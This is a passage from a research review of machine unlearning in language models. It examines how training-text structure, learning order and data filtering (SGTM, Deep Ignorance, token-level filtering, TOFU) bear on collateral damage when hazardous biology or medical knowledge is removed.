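This result doesn't contradict the SGTM experiment, because precision here means changing the right weights, not sparing retained knowledge. It does suggest that a developer can't count on a method to find a separation that exists in the weights. The *LACUNA* masks also pick single weights at random, while SGTM reserves whole heads and units. Two weights in the same matrix can feed the same activation even if they belong to different groups, so the details may be localised and still entangled. Applying the three separation measures to these models would show whether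 they are. Comparing their collateral damage with that of similar models trained without masks would help isolate the effect of localisation.

Other properties may also have changed, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. One likely candidate is general knowledge, which models learn slightly more slowly under SGTM. Shilov and colleagues estimate that this slowdown is equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. The separated models may also have learned less biology, because biology data trains fewer parameters during the SGTM steps. The researchers measured every change from each model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 could mean a larger share of knowledge lost in a model that knew less biology to begin with.

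*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) provides some support. It compares networks before and after grokking, a late stage of training in which a network that had only memorised its examples starts to generalise. After grokking, the forget and retain gradients were less similar in direction, and unlearning did less collateral damage. Reserved parameters can't explain this, because the checkpoints come from ordinary training. But grokked networks differ in other ways too, and better generalisation alone might protect retained knowledge.

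Both SGTM studies used small models and measured loss on text, not whether the models could still answer questions. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP. They also note that hazardous material would probably make up less of a real training set than biology did of theirs. As models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, less unlabelled Spanish leaked out of the reserved subnetwork. This trend makes it more likely that developers could separate knowledge in large models, but it is weak evidence of how much collateral damage that would prevent.

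### The same facts in different texts

A developer may be able to change how a model stores facts by rewording the training text, without masking any gradients. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* by fine-tuning models on the same invented facts in different forms. One of their data sets has 862 facts about 100 fictional people, many of whom are related.

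They unlearned some of the facts with GA and with task vectors (TV). The second method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_unlearned = θ_original − α(θ_overfit − θ_original).

The researchers plotted how much retained knowledge was left against how much of the target was left as unlearning got stronger, each as a share of its starting value. The area under this curve is 1 if the retained knowledge stays intact until the target is gone, and 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate. The table gives the area for two models when unlearning used three phrasings of each forgotten fact.

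| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B: GA | Llama2-7B: TV | Gemma2-2B: GA | Gemma2-2B: TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text per fact | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Three paraphrases, forget facts only | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Three paraphrases, retained facts only | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Three paraphrases, all facts | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Paragraphs that mix facts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
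| Same paragraphs, forgetting whole people | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

When models learned the facts from mixed paragraphs, GA removed the facts it was meant to keep at least as fast as the targets. GA did much better when the models learned the same facts one at a time, with paraphrases. The facts and their logical relations were the same in both cases, so functional dependence can't explain the difference. It must come from how the models learned the facts.

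Wu and colleagues think this happens because facts with intertwined wording become correlated in the model. The last row supports their explanation, since most of the loss in precision disappeared when the facts still shared a paragraph but each had its own sentence.

That improvement may have another cause. The texts used for unlearning were always short statements of one fact, which are much closer to the separate sentences in the last row than to a mixed paragraph. A model that learned a fact from a long, tangled sentence may respond less specifically to a short statement of it, so gradient ascent on that statement would do more general damage.

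The sixth row uses the same trained models and the same kind of short statement as the fifth. Only the choice of facts differs. When the forget set covered everything about certain people, GA on Llama rose from 0.49 to 0.55, still short of the 0.64 for separate facts. Sharing a paragraph with retained facts seems to explain only part of the problem, though the comparison is imperfect because a retained person's paragraph may name a forgotten relative. In the researchers' other data set, an extension of TOFU with fictional authors instead of families, TV on Llama rose from 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.65 for separate facts, while GA changed little.

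Training on paraphrases of the forget facts made unlearning less precise, while training on paraphrases of the retained facts usually made it more precise. A model that sees three paraphrases of a fact also gets three times as much training on it, so the extra training may explain these results as well as any change in structure would. Paraphrasing both sets helped in nearly every case, which is harder to explain by one set getting more training than the other.

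The experiment covers only facts added by fine-tuning, and the researchers leave pretraining for later work. Still, it suggests an easy precaution for a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records: writing each fact in its own sentence.

### Learning order and pretrained facts

The order in which a model is trained on the same texts can change how much damage unlearning does. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four data sets, including safety training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. They varied only whether the safety training came first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals.

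Many of the models forgot unequal amounts, but one pair of runs on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forgot almost the same amount. With a variant of NPO, the log probability of refusals fell by 1.47 whether the safety stage had come second or third. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, changed by −0.22 when the safety stage had come second and by +0.04 when it had come third. Knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors suffered more when the safety stage had come third, with a utility score of 0.20 compared with 0.33 when it had come second, where 1 means no change. The learning order therefore affected which ability suffered, at least in this pair.

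It is tempting to conclude that the order changed the models' entanglement, but the paper's own theory shows that it needn't have. Take two linear models that learned the same data in opposite orders, and let Δθ_0 be the difference between their weights. After t steps of gradient ascent on k forget examples with features X, the difference is

Δθ_t = (I + M)^t Δθ_0, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Any part of the difference between the two models that lies in the directions of the forget examples grows exponentially. The models drift apart because they started with different errors on the forget set. A linear model's features are fixed, so the overlap between any two examples is exactly the same in both models. A difference in collateral damage between two networks therefore doesn't show by itself that one is more entangled. Wybitul and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring separation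 before unlearning.

The point in training at which a model learned a fact also seems to affect unlearning on a larger scale. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUAL, a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts that records how well known each fact is. The paper compares unlearning directly from a pretrained model with unlearning after an extra round of fine-tuning on the forget data. The extra round made forgetting smoother and easier to tune, and raised retention by 10–50%. Without it, unlearning was unstable, and the models tended either to relearn the facts or to forget catastrophically.

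This is surprising because, in the paraphrasing results, more training on the forget facts made unlearning less precise. Perhaps fine-tuning gives the model a new and fairly separate route to each fact, which unlearning can then block with little damage. The older route from pretraining might survive, in which case the better retention would partly reflect shallower forgetting. An evaluator could check this by asking for the facts in forms that the fine-tuning never used.

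If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove cleanly than knowledge acquired in pretraining, benchmarks of fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, will underestimate the damage from removing pretrained knowledge like virology.

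## Models that never learned the forgotten material

A model that never learned the target material can help separate abilities that need that material from abilities that the unlearning procedure broke. Suppose a language model answers 70% of immunology questions correctly, but only 55% after a developer removes its knowledge of virology. Another model, trained on the same text without the virology, answers 68% correctly. In this invented example, the missing virology accounts for 2 of the 15 lost points. The other 13 come from how the original network stored the two subjects or from the unlearning method.

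Functional dependence is a claim about every model, so one counterexample refutes it. A model that is good at immunology but knows no virology would show that immunology doesn't need virology. A model that never saw the virology texts and is worse at immunology is much weaker evidence for dependence, because it may have missed some immunology texts too.

Researchers who study small image classifiers can simply retrain them without the forget set. For a language model, they have to filter the target out of the training text and pretrain from scratch, which is expensive.

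### A model without hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, under a compute contract of $476,000. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The filter had up to two steps:

1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which gave a list of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
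2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on labelled examples, read the flagged documents and discarded only those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A less strict version added the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

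O'Brien and colleagues also removed 405 of the WMDP test's 1,273 biology questions, leaving 868, because three language models could answer them from the options alone. In a separate completion test, the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 25% on either WMDP test.

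| Filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only, both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords only, classifier added in final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier, both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Filtering hardly affected the average score on the four general tests, which are MMLU, two tests of common sense and one of reading comprehension. The MMLU losses of up to 1.7 points are hard to interpret, because the paper elsewhere gives a score of 45.7% for what seems to be the same unfiltered model. At least at this scale, general abilities don't depend on the hazardous biology.

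The effect of filtering on benign biology knowledge is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues measured this knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out topics such as virology that overlap with WMDP. They describe the effects of filtering on general knowledge as minor, but they claim no net loss only for abilities outside biology. The overall MMLU score would barely reflect a loss in benign biology, because only two of its 57 topics cover it. If every topic counted equally, losing 10 points on both would lower the total by less than 0.4 points.

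The unfiltered model had also learned little hazardous biology. It scored 43% on the repaired multiple-choice test, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If advanced immunology depends on advanced virology, that dependence would not show up in a model that had barely learned either.

### Filtered and unlearned models on the same test

O'Brien and colleagues also suppressed hazardous biology knowledge in the unfiltered model with Circuit-Breaking, the method behind the Representation Rerouting models that Che and colleagues tested. Circuit-Breaking and filtering had similarly small effects on tests of general knowledge, so those tests showed little collateral damage to explain.

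The two kinds of model differed much more on reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set. In the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this version, but the Circuit-Breaking models often failed.

Understanding such an abstract therefore doesn't require the hazardous knowledge that filtering removed, so functional dependence can't explain why the Circuit-Breaking models failed. The most likely cause is the method, which trains a model to scramble its activations on this kind of text.

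More thorough forgetting can't explain the failure either, because Circuit-Breaking impaired reading more than filtering did while removing less knowledge. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the Circuit-Breaking models quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

Whether this counts as collateral damage depends on the developer's aim. O'Brien and colleagues treat it as an advantage, because an attacker could otherwise give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt. But a vaccine researcher who wanted a summary of the same abstract would lose a useful tool.

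### Removing biology and testing medicine

Shilov and colleagues report results for subjects close to the target. Besides their SGTM models, they trained ordinary 254-million-parameter models on filtered versions of Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

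Raw losses are hard to compare between subjects, so the researchers converted them into amounts of computation. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve for each group of subjects,

ℓ = αC^(−β),

where ℓ is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and α and β are constants. If the unfiltered model has loss ℓ_0 and the filtered one has loss ℓ, the compute penalty is

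1 − (ℓ_0/ℓ)^(1/β).

A penalty of 7% means the filtered model does as well as an unfiltered one trained with 93% of the computation. A negative penalty means it does better than the unfiltered model.

| Subjects tested | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

The two filters removed almost the same amount of biology by this measure, but the strict one did far more harm to the adjacent subjects. Nearly all of that extra harm must come from discarding articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Someone who had only the strictly filtered model might wrongly conclude that medicine depends heavily on biology.

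The weak filter's 7% penalty is a better estimate of the dependence. Shilov and colleagues think that some loss is inherent in removing biology, and that a perfect filter would cause more loss than the weak one, since the weak filter leaves in any biology that appears in medical articles.

The penalty may also be an underestimate, because removing biology without reducing the number of training steps gave every other subject about 4% more training. General knowledge improved by the equivalent of 10% more computation, while the adjacent subjects got worse despite the same extra training. If they would otherwise have improved as much as general knowledge did, removing biology set them back by about 17 points rather than 7.

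But the penalty may overstate the loss of medical knowledge. An article about a disease may explain how a cell makes a protein, and a model that never learned biology will predict that passage badly even if its medical knowledge is intact. Average loss on the article counts this as damage to medicine, although the missing knowledge is biology that the model was meant to lack.

These models would make a good reference for unlearning. An experimenter could unlearn biology from the unfiltered model until its biology loss matched that of the weakly filtered model, then compare the two models' losses on medicine. Any extra medicine loss in the unlearned model would come from entanglement, the unlearning method, or differences in how much medical text each model had seen.

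The filtered and unlearned models would also have to relearn at the same speed. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps of further training to reach the ordinary model's biology loss, while 50 were enough after RMU. Shilov and colleagues did not report RMU's effect on the adjacent subjects.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents inevitably removes some useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce this loss by removing only the tokens about medicine. They wanted to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving the neighbouring field of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

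Rathi and Radford used a small classifier to mark each token as medical or not. In one version, they let the model read the medical tokens but excluded its predictions of them from the training loss. In another, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. For comparison, they trained models on text with whole medical documents removed.

One experiment compared token filters with document filters on models with 521 million parameters, varying the filters' strictness to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology. At least some of the harm that document filters did to biology was therefore avoidable, and it probably occurred because they discarded useful biology text along with the medicine.

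In the largest models, token filtering reduced accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions to about chance. Accuracy on biology questions fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected. The version with placeholders raised the model's loss on medical text to that of an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Rathi and Radford also removed medical tokens from their biology test texts, so loss on those texts mixes the two subjects less than loss on Shilov and colleagues' medical articles does.

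Medicine relies on biology more than the reverse. A student can learn how cells divide without studying cancer treatment, but would struggle to understand cancer treatment without knowing how cells divide. So although biology suffered little damage in this experiment, that doesn't show that removing biology would do little damage to medicine. Shilov and colleagues tested the removal of biology. For the same reason, a developer can't find out whether removing virology must harm immunology by removing immunology and testing virology.

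Rathi and Radford also found a loss that looks like real dependence on the missing knowledge. Their filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Telling medical specialities apart plausibly requires some medical knowledge.

After a little training to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A model evidently doesn't need to know medicine to learn when to refuse, although some ways of filtering out medical material make this harder to learn.

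### How filtering can mislead

A filtered model usually differs from the original in more ways than the missing target material. The table shows how four common problems bias the estimate of functional dependence.

| Problem | Neighbour's score in the filtered model | Estimated dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The filter discards harmless text about the neighbour | Too low | Too high |
| The filter misses some of the target | Too high | Too low |
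| Extra text about the neighbour fills the gap | Too high | Too low |
| The neighbour's test includes target knowledge | Too low | Too high |

The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* had the first two problems, though to very different degrees. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its list included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". If a model trained on such heavily filtered data still matched the unfiltered one on benign biology, that would be especially good evidence against dependence. If it did worse, the missing harmless text could be the reason.

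Even a little text that slips past a filter can matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in otherwise English documents. They also point out that text can help a model acquire an ability without containing the relevant knowledge, so a filter that looks for medical content may miss text that helps a model learn medicine. If a filtered model has learned some virology from such sources, its doing well in immunology doesn't prove that it could do so without virology.

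Filtering also seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't need precise knowledge. A filtered model may therefore be a reasonable reference when the target is virology but a poor one when it is toxicity.

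### Possible to train, but possible to edit?

Even with a perfect filter, the fact that a new model can learn a neighbouring subject without the forgotten material doesn't prove that a developer can remove that material from an existing model without damage. The two models may have learned the subject differently. For example, an ordinary model might answer a question about flu vaccines by using what it knows about how the virus enters a cell, while a model trained without virology might have learned the answer directly from leaflets for patients. The question can therefore be answered without virology, but removing virology from the ordinary model would still break its answer.

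Under the definitions used here, that loss comes from entanglement, since the ordinary network answers using knowledge that another network doesn't need. A developer might repair the loss by training the model on the leaflets, but that would teach the model a new way to answer. It wouldn't mean that a more careful unlearning method could have preserved the old one.

If the architectures match, a developer can trivially turn any model into the filtered one by replacing all of its weights. The filtered model is proof that suitable weights exist, but not that an unlearning method could find them from the original weights, or do so with less compute than retraining.

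### An exact reference with invented facts

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problems of filtering by using invented facts. A model can learn about its fictional authors only from the benchmark's questions, and each question is about a known author. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the retained authors therefore gives an exact reference, with no target knowledge left in and no harmless text removed by mistake.

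Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten material can show when unlearning has removed too much. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares retrained models' answers with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrained models scored above 0.9 on authors they had studied and roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on authors they had never seen, presumably because answers about different authors use similar phrases. An unlearned model that scores near zero on the forgotten authors has therefore lost more than the facts about them.

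Older methods often overshot in this way. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that the baseline methods generally had much lower overlap scores than the retrained model and wrote mostly nonsense about the forgotten authors. NPO lost 17% of its general utility on average, while the paper's own method lost almost none.

The drawback of TOFU is that nothing else a model knows depends on the benchmark's fictional authors. A model doesn't learn about them alongside history or biology during pretraining, the way it learns virology alongside immunology. A method that does little damage on TOFU may therefore still harm a model's knowledge of immunology when used to remove virology.

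A benchmark could include functional dependence by inventing facts that follow from one another. Suppose a model learns that Ana's mother is Berta and that Berta's mother is Clara. If a developer removes the fact about Berta's mother, the model should no longer be able to infer that Clara is Ana's grandmother, unless another text says so. Retraining without that fact would show exactly which answers depended on it. The benchmark would still lack the entanglement found in real writing about overlapping subjects. To study that, researchers need models trained on filtered data, even though those models are imperfect.
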